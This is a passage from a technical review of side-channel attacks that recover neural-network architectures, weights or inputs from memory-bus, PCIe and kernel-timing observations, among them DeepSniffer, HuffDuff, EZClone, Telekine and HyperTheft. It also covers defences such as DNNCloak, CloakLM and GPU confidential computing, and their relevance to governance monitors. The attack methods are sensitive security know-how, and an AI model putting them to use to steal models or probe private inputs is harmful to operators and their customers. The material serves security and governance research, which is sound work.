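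In simulations, this correctly predicted the output of a ResNet-20 with ten classes 77 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For AlexNet with the ImageNet dataset, which has far more classes, it was correct 24 per cent of the time. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker count only groups of eight values, roughly as a cache would, accuracy fell to 51 per cent for ResNet-20 and 20 per cent for AlexNet, still far better than chance. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the attack would work on real systems. If it did, a monitor that recorded memory addresses to check an operator's model could also collect information about the operator's customers.

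### Compressed networks and HuffDuff

The size equations stop working when an accelerator stores a network in compressed form. Developers often prune a trained network by setting unimportant weights to zero, and an accelerator designed for sparse networks stores only the non-zero weights. The observer can count these but doesn't know how many zeros were left out. For example, a count of 307,200 fits a layer with 96 input channels and 128 unpruned 5 × 5 filters, but it also fits the same layer with 256 filters and half of the weights removed. Similarly, the observer can count only the non-zero outputs, and that count changes with every image.

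HuffDuff, an attack presented at ASPLOS 2023, measures filter widths without using the total volume of data. Shrivastava and Sarangi explain how it works and reproduce its main effect. The attacker sends images that contain a single non-zero pixel, moves that pixel one place at a time, and counts the non-zero values in each output. A pixel in the middle of an image affects every output value within the filter's reach, while one near the edge affects fewer because part of that reach falls outside the image.

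The effect is easiest to see with a single row of *n* pixels and a filter 2*k* + 1 values wide. If none of the filter's weights are zero, a pixel at position *a* affects this many output values:

- *a* + *k*, if *a* is between 1 and *k*
- *n* − *a* + *k* + 1, if *a* is between *n* − *k* and *n*
- 2*k* + 1 everywhere else

A filter five values wide has *k* = 2, so moving the pixel inwards from the edge gives counts of 3, 4, 5, 5 and so on. If pruning has removed the second and fourth weights, the counts become 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, ignoring any values that ReLU turns into zero. They still level off at the third position, which reveals the filter's width. Pruning the outermost weights could make a filter look narrower than it is, but a layer has many filters, and some would probably keep their outermost weights.

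Shrivastava and Sarangi tried filters of three, five and seven values with up to 60 per cent of the weights removed, and found that the pattern still depended on the filter's width. In a small five-layer network, the effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened with depth. HuffDuff mainly recovers filter sizes, and the attacker must be able to send specially designed images. A monitor that only watches traffic couldn't use it unless the operator agreed to run test inputs.

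### More and less detailed views of memory traffic

Observing traffic inside the accelerator can remove the ambiguity that left 24 candidate architectures for AlexNet. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) studies chips in which many small processing elements pass data directly to one another. These chips reuse each number as often as possible before fetching another, and the pattern of reuse depends on the layer's shape.

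For example, suppose four processing elements calculate four neighbouring outputs in a row. With a stride of 1, they start with inputs 1 to 4. For the next weight they need inputs 2 to 5, three of which they already have, so they fetch only one new value. With a stride of 2, they start with inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 and then need 2, 4, 6 and 8, all of which are new. An observer can therefore infer the stride from the number of new reads, even when the total volume of data doesn't reveal it.

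Weerasena and Mishra report recovering the complete architectures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2, using some assumptions about typical pooling layers. Their method relies on reads between the chip's own buffer and its processing elements, which a monitor outside the chip, such as a probe on the external memory bus, wouldn't see. An attacker might observe these reads through a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture, a risk that Weerasena and Mishra raise for chips with complex supply chains.

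An observer might also need less information than Hua and colleagues assumed. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack that uses only the amount of traffic on the memory bus over time, without addresses. It works because the accelerator can't load all the weights in advance and has to fetch them during inference. One classifier finds the layer boundaries in the bandwidth trace, and another assigns dimensions to each segment. Because the attack relies on learned patterns instead of exact equations, its results probably depend on how closely the victim's layers resemble those in the training data.

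Most of this research concerns image networks. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reviews 30 to 40 representative side-channel studies, mainly from 2020 to 2025. Its example of leakage through memory accesses is an attack on convolutional accelerators, and it lists threats to transformers, the design behind today's language models, as future work. Transformers would need different equations, and many of their layers are the same size, which creates an ambiguity discussed in a later section.

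### What it costs to hide the access pattern

The most thorough defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which keeps moving data to new addresses and adds dummy accesses so that the sequence of accesses reveals nothing about the program. According to Liu and colleagues, even the best versions need on the order of log *N* accesses for every original one, where *N* is the number of addresses in memory. For a billion addresses, log<sub>2</sub> *N* is about 30. Liu and colleagues consider ORAM impractical for this purpose because memory access already limits the speed of most neural networks.

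They propose hiding only the boundaries between layers. Shortly before each boundary, the processor reads a small set of addresses into private memory and writes the contents back, encrypted and in a random order. An observer can tell that a new layer begins somewhere in the shuffled region, but not exactly where. The processor also randomises the layout of the whole memory once, in advance, and adds dummy accesses to the shuffled regions.

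Across the four simulated networks, shuffling up to 64 addresses at a time increased memory accesses by 4.5 per cent on average, and shuffling up to 512 increased them by 39 per cent. The worst case was an 88 per cent increase for a five-layer network. The number of candidate architectures rose by many orders of magnitude. Che and Wang object that shuffling can't hide the read-after-write dependencies, and that the table recording where everything went would be too large to keep on the chip.

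The defence also leaves the approximate size of each layer visible. AlexNet's second layer writes 43,264 values, so an uncertainty of several hundred accesses at each layer boundary changes the total by only a few per cent. A monitor could therefore still estimate the model's size, even though a thief trying to recover the exact architecture would face a huge number of candidates.

Che and Wang's own defence, DNNCloak, splits each layer into a random number of smaller ones, which creates false boundaries. It also keeps a random part of each output on the chip so that the observer can't add the pieces together. Finally, it adds dummy accesses to pooling layers so that their access rate matches that of convolutional layers. With an average of 32 pieces per layer, the number of candidates for AlexNet rose from 24 to 1.28 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

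In simulations of four image networks, these measures increased memory access time by 26 per cent. The full version of DNNCloak reduced it by 14 per cent compared with an unprotected network, because it prunes 40 per cent of the weights. The unprotected network could also be pruned, so 26 per cent is the fairer estimate of how much hiding the architecture slows memory access.

Some software defences pad or split a network's layers before it runs. Che and Wang argue that these can fail because the altered network gives the same answers as the original and is just as useful to steal. Shrivastava and Sarangi add that padding with zeros doesn't change the number of non-zero values, which HuffDuff counts.

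Their alternative, SparseLock, compresses and encrypts the data in small tiles and packs the tiles into bins of a fixed size. The accelerator always fetches a whole bin, so the observer can't tell how many tiles it holds or how well each one compressed. They report performance about 47 per cent better than DNNCloak's, largely because their compression leaves less data to move. A larger network would presumably still need more bins, so the total traffic would still roughly indicate its size.

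## Learning the layer sequence from GPU memory and PCIe events

The size equations for dedicated accelerators don't work on a GPU, because its caches keep part of the traffic off the memory bus. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, also adds traffic by using temporary working memory that an observer could mistake for weights. The GPU translates each address twice between the program and the memory chips, and the observer doesn't know either mapping.

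Layer boundaries are also harder to find. According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, the early version of DeepSniffer, a single convolution can run as more than ten kernels, and cuDNN picks one of seven ways to compute it at run time. A typical network uses between 65 and 1,500 kernels, so an observer can't count the layers directly.

Hu and colleagues designed DeepSniffer to address these problems. It infers the layer types first, then the connections and finally the sizes, so a poor size estimate can't affect the earlier steps.

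### What the observer measures

DeepSniffer describes each kernel with five numbers.

| Measurement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Running time | Launch and completion messages on PCIe |
| Volume of data read | Memory bus |
| Volume of data written | Memory bus |
| Ratio of input to output | Volumes written by the previous kernel and this one |
| Dependency distance | Addresses on the memory bus |

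A kernel's dependency distance is how far it is in the sequence from the earliest kernel whose output it reads. The distance is short in a simple chain of layers and longer where a shortcut skips several layers.

Hu and colleagues consider two attackers. The first cannot see addresses, but estimates memory traffic from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions and times the kernels using either those emissions or a spy program on the same GPU. Without addresses, this attacker cannot determine the dependency distance and can recover only networks that form a single chain, such as AlexNet and VGG, where the order of the layers gives the connections. The second attacker taps both PCIe and the memory bus, and can use the addresses to recover networks with shortcuts or branches, such as ResNet.

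Both attackers measure traffic to device memory. Hu and colleagues did not test whether an observer could identify layers from PCIe events alone.

### Borrowing from speech recognition

The measurements for one kernel often fit several types of layer. ReLU and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, both write roughly as much data as they read, and some convolution kernels look similar. In the early version's experiments, a classifier that considered each kernel separately misidentified about 30 per cent of them, and about half on the most complex networks.

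Speech recognition has a similar problem, because a short sound can be ambiguous without the words around it. Neural network layers also follow common patterns. Batch normalisation and then ReLU often follow a convolution, while a dense layer rarely comes straight after one, because there is little point in two linear operations in a row.

DeepSniffer uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to exploit these patterns. An LSTM reads a sequence in order and retains information about earlier items. For each kernel, it gives a probability for each of seven layer types: convolution, dense, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation. The last two combine the outputs of different branches. A decoder then searches for the most probable overall layer sequence.

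The decoder uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a technique for matching sequences of different lengths. A recording contains many more slices of sound than letters, just as a network runs more kernels than layers. CTC merges repeated labels, so three convolution kernels followed by a ReLU kernel can become one convolution layer and one ReLU layer. During training, the LSTM learns to minimise:

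- cost = −log *P*(*L*\* | *X*)

Here *X* is the sequence of kernel measurements, *L*\* is the correct sequence of layers, and *P* is the total probability of every kernel labelling that produces *L*\*. The training data therefore doesn't have to specify which kernels belong to which layer.

Hu and colleagues randomly generated 8,500 networks from common building blocks, varying their dimensions, shortcuts and branches. They ran these networks on an NVIDIA K40 GPU, trained the LSTM on 80 per cent of them and used the rest for validation. The attacker needs no information about the victim model, but needs a similar GPU and similar software to produce the training data.

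### How accurate the sequences were

The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true one.

| Network | Attacker sees addresses? | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
| VGG19 | No | 0.017 |
| ResNet34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-Large | Yes | 0.144 |

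A low error rate can still mean many mistakes in a deep network. ResNet152 has about 500 layers when batch normalisation, ReLU and additions count separately, so an error rate of 0.068 means about 35 mistakes. Many of these may be minor. In the early version's ResNet34 example, the mistakes were extra ReLU layers, while the convolutions, additions and dense layer were all correct. An extra ReLU doesn't change the size of the data, so it has little effect on the later steps.

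Memory addresses helped only a little in identifying layers. On random networks with both additions and concatenations, they reduced the error rate from 0.12 to 0.10, and on simple chains it was 0.06 with or without them. They were mainly useful for showing how the layers connect.

NASNet-Large, which an automated search designed, had the highest error rate. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its depth and complex connections. It may also resemble the training networks less closely than the others. *NASPY* extends the approach to automatically designed networks, including less common operations such as separable and dilated convolutions. Its two sequence models had error rates of 3.2 and 11.3 per cent. This suggests that the method can learn new kinds of layer from suitable training data. The method would need such data to reconstruct language models, because attention isn't one of DeepSniffer's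 seven layer types.

### Recovering connections and sizes

To find the connections between layers, DeepSniffer compares the addresses each layer reads with the addresses each earlier layer wrote. If any match, it connects the two layers. If a layer still has no successor, DeepSniffer connects it to the next layer in the sequence.

This works with an incomplete address trace, because a single match is enough. Caches hide only part of the relevant traffic, because the GPU runs one branch at a time and the earlier branch's output has often left the cache by the time the two branches meet. Addition layers fetched more than 98 per cent of their reads from memory, and concatenation layers more than 50 per cent.

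A match can be misleading if the software has reused an address, which Zhu and colleagues found in their attack on larger models. Hu and colleagues don't describe a rule for this. Counting only the most recent write before each read would probably solve it.

DeepSniffer estimates layers' input and output sizes from the ReLU layers, because more than 98 per cent of a ReLU layer's reads go to memory. The volume it reads from memory is therefore close to the full size of its input. Its output is the same size, so the previous layer's output and the next layer's input must be that size too. The early version of DeepSniffer also uses the sizes of PCIe copies to estimate the network's first input and final output.

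Hu and colleagues report up to 98 per cent accuracy in estimating the input and output sizes of most layer types. Estimates for dense layers were less accurate because these layers usually come near the end of the network, where there is so little data that the cache can hold much of it. The estimates for ResNet18 were within about 1 per cent of the real sizes throughout.

| Part of ResNet18 | Estimated output values | Real output values |
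|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 803,008 | 112² × 64 = 802,816 |
| First group of blocks | 200,968 | 56² × 64 = 200,704 |
| Second group | 100,544–100,616 | 28² × 128 = 100,352 |
| Third group | 50,368–50,440 | 14² × 256 = 50,176 |
| Fourth group | 25,280–25,352 | 7² × 512 = 25,088 |

Even an accurate count of a layer's output values doesn't determine its dimensions. The 802,816 values from ResNet18's first convolution could be 64 channels of 112 × 112 values or 16 channels of 224 × 224. Hu and colleagues assume that the data is square and the stride is 1, then try different filter widths. This convolution has a stride of 2, so assuming a stride of 1 and suitable padding for a 224-pixel image would give 16 channels instead of 64. DeepSniffer also doesn't use the number of weights, which narrowed the options for AlexNet on a dedicated accelerator.

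Hu and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They randomly chose four sets of dimensions that satisfied their constraints for ResNet18, and none matched the original. DeepSniffer therefore reconstructs an approximate architecture, without the weights.

### Emulated measurements and added noise

Hu and colleagues used the GPU's performance counters to emulate a probe, rather than attaching one to either bus. The counters gave them running times and data volumes. They don't explain how they collected the address trace used to infer the connections between layers. They argue that bus snooping is practical and cheap, and point to existing tools for recording memory traffic, but their results don't show how well DeepSniffer would work with a real probe.

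Hu and colleagues tested how inaccurate measurements affect the error rate. Random noise of up to 5 per cent left the average error rate at about 0.08, and noise of up to 30 per cent raised it to 0.16. They concluded that dummy reads and writes would be a weak defence, and suggested that false read-after-write dependencies might work better. Random noise is probably easier to handle than a consistent difference, such as one caused by a larger GPU cache. They also found that TensorFlow and Caffe2 schedule kernels similarly to PyTorch, but reported no error rates for those frameworks or for other GPUs.

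DeepSniffer could have more trouble on newer systems. It uses kernel launch messages to time each kernel and match memory traffic to it, but software that replays recorded sequences of kernels may remove those messages. On GPUs with HBM, the observer probably couldn't monitor the memory bus either, as discussed in a later section.

### What the 75.9 per cent success rate measures

DeepSniffer's best-known result comes from using the recovered architecture in a second attack, which relies on adversarial examples. These are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. An attacker who can't see inside the victim network can train substitute networks, create images that fool them, and hope the same images also fool the victim.

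Hu and colleagues tried this against ResNet18 with 100 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. They counted the attack as a success only if ResNet18 assigned an image to the wrong class the attacker had chosen. They trained four substitutes for each version of the attack.

| Architectures of the substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
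| ResNet family, without ResNet18 | 43.0% |
| Recovered with DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The 75.9 per cent figure is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of the architecture that DeepSniffer recovered. The attack worked even though all four recovered architectures had the wrong dimensions, which shows that an approximate architecture is useful to an attacker.

An attacker who knew only that the victim model belonged to the ResNet family would have reached 43 per cent, which is higher than the usual baseline of 14.6 to 25.5 per cent for attackers who don't know the architecture. Hu and colleagues did not test substitutes with the exact ResNet18 architecture, so it isn't clear whether reconstruction would be any better than picking the right model from a list of well-known ones.

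### Identifying a known model from totals

Picking a model from a list takes much less information than reconstructing its layer sequence. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) identified the 36 image-classification architectures in a version of PyTorch's vision library with 100 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would be right less than 3 per cent of the time.

O’Brien Weiss and colleagues used nvprof to profile each program as it ran ten inferences. Each profile gave the number of calls to each kernel and its total, average, shortest and longest running times, but not the order in which the kernels ran. They collected 50 profiles of each architecture, used 38 to train a classifier and tested it on the other 12.

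Three measurements were enough for several types of classifier:

- the total time in a convolution kernel
- the average time per call to a batch normalisation kernel
- the total time in a kernel that compares arrays

Classifiers that were given only which kernels had run, without timings, were right about half the time. The best classifiers also made no mistakes on networks trained on different data, or on networks with half their capacity pruned. Pruning made little difference because PyTorch still performs the calculations for the pruned weights.

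EZClone performs closed-set identification among 36 candidates, so its perfect score is not comparable with DeepSniffer's error rates.

EZClone also uses software, the profiler nvprof, instead of a bus probe. Running nvprof normally requires administrator rights, and its profile lists the kernels by name. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an observer could get the same information from unencrypted PCIe traffic by learning to recognise the kernels, as Zhu and colleagues did. Encryption would hide the kernels' identities and leave the observer with only timings.

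Changing the GPU reduced accuracy considerably. The best classifier identified the correct architecture 72 per cent of the time when trained on profiles from a Quadro RTX 8000 and tested on a Tesla T4, and 75 per cent of the time in the opposite direction. It still chose the correct family 97 per cent of the time. A governance monitor using this approach would therefore need reference profiles from the same type of GPU. These are quick to collect, since most of the classifiers needed only one 45-second profile per architecture, and profiling all 36 architectures took less than half an hour.

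### What CloakLM hides from a bus observer

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect against both bus observers and software that reads GPU memory. Their threat model includes an attacker with a physical probe on PCIe, as well as other hosts and GPUs that can reach the victim's memory.

CloakLM loads layers in random order and also moves the weights to scattered pages of GPU memory. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scattering reduced the share of address ranges stored in contiguous physical pages from 91 to 2 per cent. Jain and colleagues reassembled 11 GB of an unprotected model from a memory dump, but with CloakLM they could not reassemble even 64 MB in the same time.

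CloakLM also fills spare PCIe capacity with dummy transfers, which increased the time to copy 48 GB out of the GPU from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

These measures protect the weights but not the architecture. Jain and colleagues exclude DeepSniffer from their threat model because they classify it as a timing attack. They describe such attacks as injecting PCIe traffic and measuring the delays, but DeepSniffer is passive and injects none.

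CloakLM would probably do little to stop DeepSniffer. Moving weights to different pages doesn't change the order of the kernels or how much data they read, and should barely affect their running times. DeepSniffer also finds the connections between layers from the addresses of their outputs, whereas CloakLM moves the weights. CloakLM's dummy transfers might make launch and completion times harder to measure, but Jain and colleagues did not test this.

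A monitor that relied on the volume of PCIe traffic would have more difficulty. While a model was loading, CloakLM raised traffic on the link to about 30 GB per second, compared with a peak of 6 GB per second without it. An operator could therefore hide the true volume of transfers with no measurable slowdown once the model was running.

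## What an encrypted link still reveals

Encryption hides everything the Hermes attack extracted from PCIe payloads. It doesn't hide when a transfer happened, which way it went or roughly how large it was. Any other visible details depend on where the data is encrypted. NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts data before it reaches the link, while the PCIe standard's own scheme encrypts packets on the link.

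### Staging buffers

On a server with confidential computing, the customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory so that the server's owner can't read it, which also prevents the GPU from reading it. To send data to the GPU, NVIDIA's software encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The GPU copies the ciphertext across PCIe and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results come back the same way in reverse.

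*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State University, traces how encryption keys are set up on an H100. When the system starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive many keys from it. Bulk copies alone use 32, because each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one per direction for user programs and one per direction for drivers.

The data is encrypted before it is put into packets, so the packet headers remain unencrypted. A protocol analyser on the link could still read each packet's type, length, tag and address. It could use the addresses to work out which packets belong together, as Zhu and colleagues did, but the reassembled data would be ciphertext.

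Encryption barely changes the size of the data. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to its host and recorded 17,505 decryption calls, which handled 8.44 GiB, about 2 per cent more than the data itself. The calls averaged about 517 KB, which matches the size of the staging buffers. An observer who counted bytes while a model was loading could therefore probably estimate the model's size closely.

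### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

The IBM and Ohio State researchers found six routes by which data moves between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, each with its own protection.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls | The driver's commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue and message headers |
| Control-processor transfers | Small reads and writes of GPU memory by the driver | Running time, which varies with size |
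| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory | Operations that manage memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, inputs, kernel code and launches | Unknown |

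A remote procedure call is a message that asks another processor to run a function. The headers that NVIDIA leaves in plaintext include a sequence number and the number of queue elements each message uses. The researchers say that when a message uses more than one element, an observer can infer the type of call with high accuracy. An attacker who controls the host can also change the queue's pointers, which could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls.

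These calls handle initialisation and resource management, so they probably reveal more about when a program starts or requests memory than about a network's layers. An analyser on the link should capture the same plaintext headers when the GPU fetches the messages.

The possible timing leak is on the second path. The researchers timed all 4,394 transfers during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the call itself took up most of it, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore use timing to tell small transfers from large ones but not to determine their exact sizes, and even the large ones are tiny compared with a layer's weights.

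Asad and Grunseid's measurements of ordinary copies on a B200 show a similar pattern. Their transfer rates imply that copying 4 KB took about 31 microseconds and copying 64 KB took about 35. Above about 1 MB, the time rose almost in proportion to the size. An observer who can only time transfers would therefore learn much more about weight loading than about the few bytes that return with each token.

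Memory scrubbing may reveal more about a model's size. The driver signs the erase commands, which prevents tampering, but doesn't encrypt them. They presumably include the location and length of the memory to erase, so they could show roughly how much GPU memory a program had been using.

CUDA is the most important path for reconstruction because it carries the kernels and their launches. The researchers could say less about it than about the other paths because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code. They saw the CUDA driver obtain encryption keys for this traffic, and they reason that the driver must encrypt weights, kernel code and launch arguments. They could not establish whether any launch metadata remains in plaintext.

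Confidential computing also blocks the host from reading most of the GPU's control registers. When the researchers read the register locations, 0.02 per cent returned a non-zero value, compared with 7.94 per cent without confidential computing. That still leaves 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA has not published a full description of what they hold.

### Encryption on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation. The server's confidential mode encrypts bulk copies over PCIe, the command channel, and traffic between GPUs over NVLink. The multi-GPU mode for Hopper systems left NVLink unencrypted.

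They also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but their study measures performance and assumes the security holds. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* contradicts them, stating that code and data must be in plaintext in device memory for the GPU to use them. NVIDIA describes the H100 the same way.

Confidential computing disables the kernel profiling that EZClone relies on and restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers as a precaution against timing side channels.

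An observer outside the GPU could still try to time kernel launches, but encryption slows each launch, which gives operators a reason to send fewer of them. Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing and 3.45 without it. They also imitated one token-generation step of a language model, which needed about 181 launches. With separate launches, confidential computing made the step take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph and replayed it, the step took only 4 per cent longer than without encryption.

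With suitable settings, confidential computing caused little slowdown overall. Serving a language model with 229 billion parameters was about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower because the GPUs exchanged more encrypted data. Poorly configured inference software lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed. If other operators can reproduce the smaller slowdowns, they will have less reason to leave confidential computing off, and fewer machines will have links that an attack like Hermes can read.

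### PCIe's own link encryption

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) is the PCIe standard's method of encrypting packets as they cross the link. It is separate from NVIDIA's staging buffers, and GPU support for it has been slow to arrive. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the release notes for NVIDIA's version 590 driver still listed staging buffers as the only supported method on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's B200s still sent data through staging buffers with the later version 595 driver.

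IDE is part of a set of protocols that would let a trusted GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory without a staging buffer. The plaintext queue headers in the table above would then travel inside encrypted payloads, which should hide them from both the host and an analyser on the link.

The packet headers are harder to hide, because switches need some of their contents to route packets. IDE's basic form leaves them readable. *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (2024), from the chip-design software company Cadence, describes an optional addition intended to stop attackers from learning things by analysing headers. The option encrypts part of the address, along with the byte enables, which specify which bytes of a word to read or write.

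| Part of the packet | Basic IDE | With partial header encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Type and length | Readable | Readable |
| Sender's identifier and tag | Readable | Readable |
| Byte enables | Readable | Encrypted |
| Address | Readable | Partly encrypted |

The last column's entries for type, length, identifier and tag are inferred from their absence from Cadence's list. In the example write packet from the first section, the option would hide 0f, the last two digits of the second word, and part of the address fdaff040. The first word, 40000001, would still show that the packet was a write containing one word of data.

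IDE can protect traffic in two ways, and partial header encryption is available for both. A link stream covers the connection between two neighbouring ports and, according to Cadence, encrypts all packets passing between them. A selective stream covers chosen traffic and can stay encrypted through a switch. In either case, encrypted packets carry a prefix that Cadence says identifies the stream and the set of keys in use. An observer could therefore tell the streams apart without decrypting them.

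In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center warned that flaws in the IDE standard could let an attacker with local access influence the data that devices accept from the link (*Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*). A correction to the standard addresses the flaws, but existing products may need firmware or hardware updates.

### Identifying images from kernel times

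Even if every byte is unreadable, the time each kernel takes can reveal something about the data. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Telekine* with ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In their scenario, a cloud provider wants to know what kind of image a customer has submitted but can see the image only in encrypted form.

A GPU signals the CPU when a kernel finishes, so the host's operating system can work out how long each kernel ran. Each kernel corresponds roughly to one layer, and some layers' running times vary slightly with the content of the input image. Hunt and colleagues recorded these times while ResNet50 processed images from known classes, then trained a second model to predict the class from the times alone.

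| Number of possible classes | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |

Accuracy kept falling as the number of classes grew, but with 30 classes it was still more than 1.9 times the rate for guessing. Total running time was almost useless for telling the classes apart, so the information came from the pattern across individual kernels.

Services often process images in batches, which made the attack more accurate when the images in a batch were alike. With four possible classes and batches of 32 images from a single class, the attack identified the right class 65.4 per cent of the time. When only 60 per cent of the batch came from the main class, accuracy fell to 41 per cent.

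Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPU takes a different amount of time to multiply by zero. They tested a version of ResNet50 with every weight set to zero, so every multiplication by a weight involved a zero whatever the image. The attack's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They used AMD GPUs, and preliminary tests suggested that the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA's.

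The attack identifies an input to a known model. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data, but does need kernel times from the same network for images whose classes are known. Hunt and colleagues did not try to recover an unknown architecture, and their results don't show whether kernel times would be enough to do so. Changing the architecture would probably affect the times much more than changing the image does, but the attacker would also have to work out which layer each time belonged to.

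### Making traffic independent of the data

Telekine presents a defence of the same name, which sends commands and data of fixed sizes on a fixed schedule, whatever the program is doing. During the training of image classifiers, it sent 512 kernel launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If the program has too little to send, Telekine fills the gaps with dummy copies and launches that do nothing, and it splits larger copies into pieces of the standard size.

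Keeping operations in the right order makes this difficult. A program normally copies a result back as soon as the kernel that produces it has finished, so the time of the copy reveals when the kernel ended. Telekine avoids this by scheduling launches and copies independently:

- For an input, it launches a small extra kernel that waits on the GPU until data with the right tag arrives. The program's own kernel runs after that.
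- For a result, it copies the same buffer back at each scheduled time until the expected tag appears. An observer sees the same copies whether or not the result is ready.

In Telekine, the customer's program runs on their own computer and sends encrypted commands to the GPU through an untrusted cloud server. The GPU must also hide its completion signals and collect commands at a steady rate. No GPU had such protections in 2020, so Hunt and colleagues approximated their overhead by decrypting the launch commands in software on the cloud server.

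On the unified-memory path in NVIDIA's confidential computing, the GPU reports its progress by writing encrypted signals to a staging buffer. An observer who can't read a signal may still be able to see when it changes.

The table shows training times under Telekine as multiples of the time on an unprotected GPU in the same machine as the program. Each column adds one more measure.

| Network | GPU on a remote server | With encryption | With the fixed schedule |
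|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| DenseNet | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.22 |

The fixed schedule accounts for only 3 to 6 percentage points of the slowdown. Most of the rest comes from the distance between the program and the GPU. The figures are for a round trip of 10 milliseconds, and at 50 milliseconds, training DenseNet took more than twice as long as on the unprotected GPU.

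Small inference jobs slowed down far more. ResNet took 273 milliseconds to classify a single image, compared with 20 on an unprotected server reached over the same simulated network. For a batch of 256 images, the slowdown was only 21 per cent. The slowdown for a language model that sends each token back before producing the next would probably be closer to that of the single image, although Hunt and colleagues did not test one.

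A fixed schedule can reveal the kind of work being done. Telekine used 512 launches per interval for neural networks but 32 for graph algorithms such as route-finding, so an observer could tell the two apart. Customers can hide this difference by using one schedule for everything, if they accept slower performance. All the neural networks shared one schedule, so only the length of the job would help an observer distinguish ResNet from DenseNet. An operator who adopted such a system would hide the same information from both thieves and governance monitors.

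### Repeated ciphertext in encrypted memory

Some encryption schemes reveal when a value repeats. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, CCS security conference, 2024) used this weakness to steal the function of neural networks running in encrypted CPU memory.

Processors need to encrypt large amounts of memory quickly and read any part of it without decrypting the rest. Many therefore use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the value and its address. For a value *v* at address *a*, the ciphertext *c* is:

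- *m* = *T*(*a*)
- *c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*

Here *T* turns the address into a mask *m*, *P* is the encryption function, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext doesn't change. An observer who sees the same ciphertext written to that address again knows that the two values were equal, but not what they were.

The weights are already in memory when the network runs, so these repeats come from the intermediate results of its calculations. Those results contain only partial, indirect information about the weights. Recovering each weight exactly would be unrealistic, and a few errors among millions can ruin a network. Yuan and colleagues instead generate new weights that do the same job.

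The attacker uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the weights of another network. One half compresses the record of repeated ciphertexts into a short summary, and the other half turns the summary into weights for a substitute model. To train the hypernetwork, the attacker builds many small classification tasks from their own images, trains a network for each, and records the repeated ciphertexts as each network runs. The images must be of the same general type as the victim's, such as chest X-rays, but need not show the same diseases.

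The attacker needs a record of only one run to build a substitute for a victim model that makes a yes-or-no decision. If the model has more classes, the attacker needs at least one run per class and builds a separate yes-or-no substitute for each. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with test accuracies of 77 to 97 per cent. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, but doesn't recover it either, because the substitute can have a different structure.

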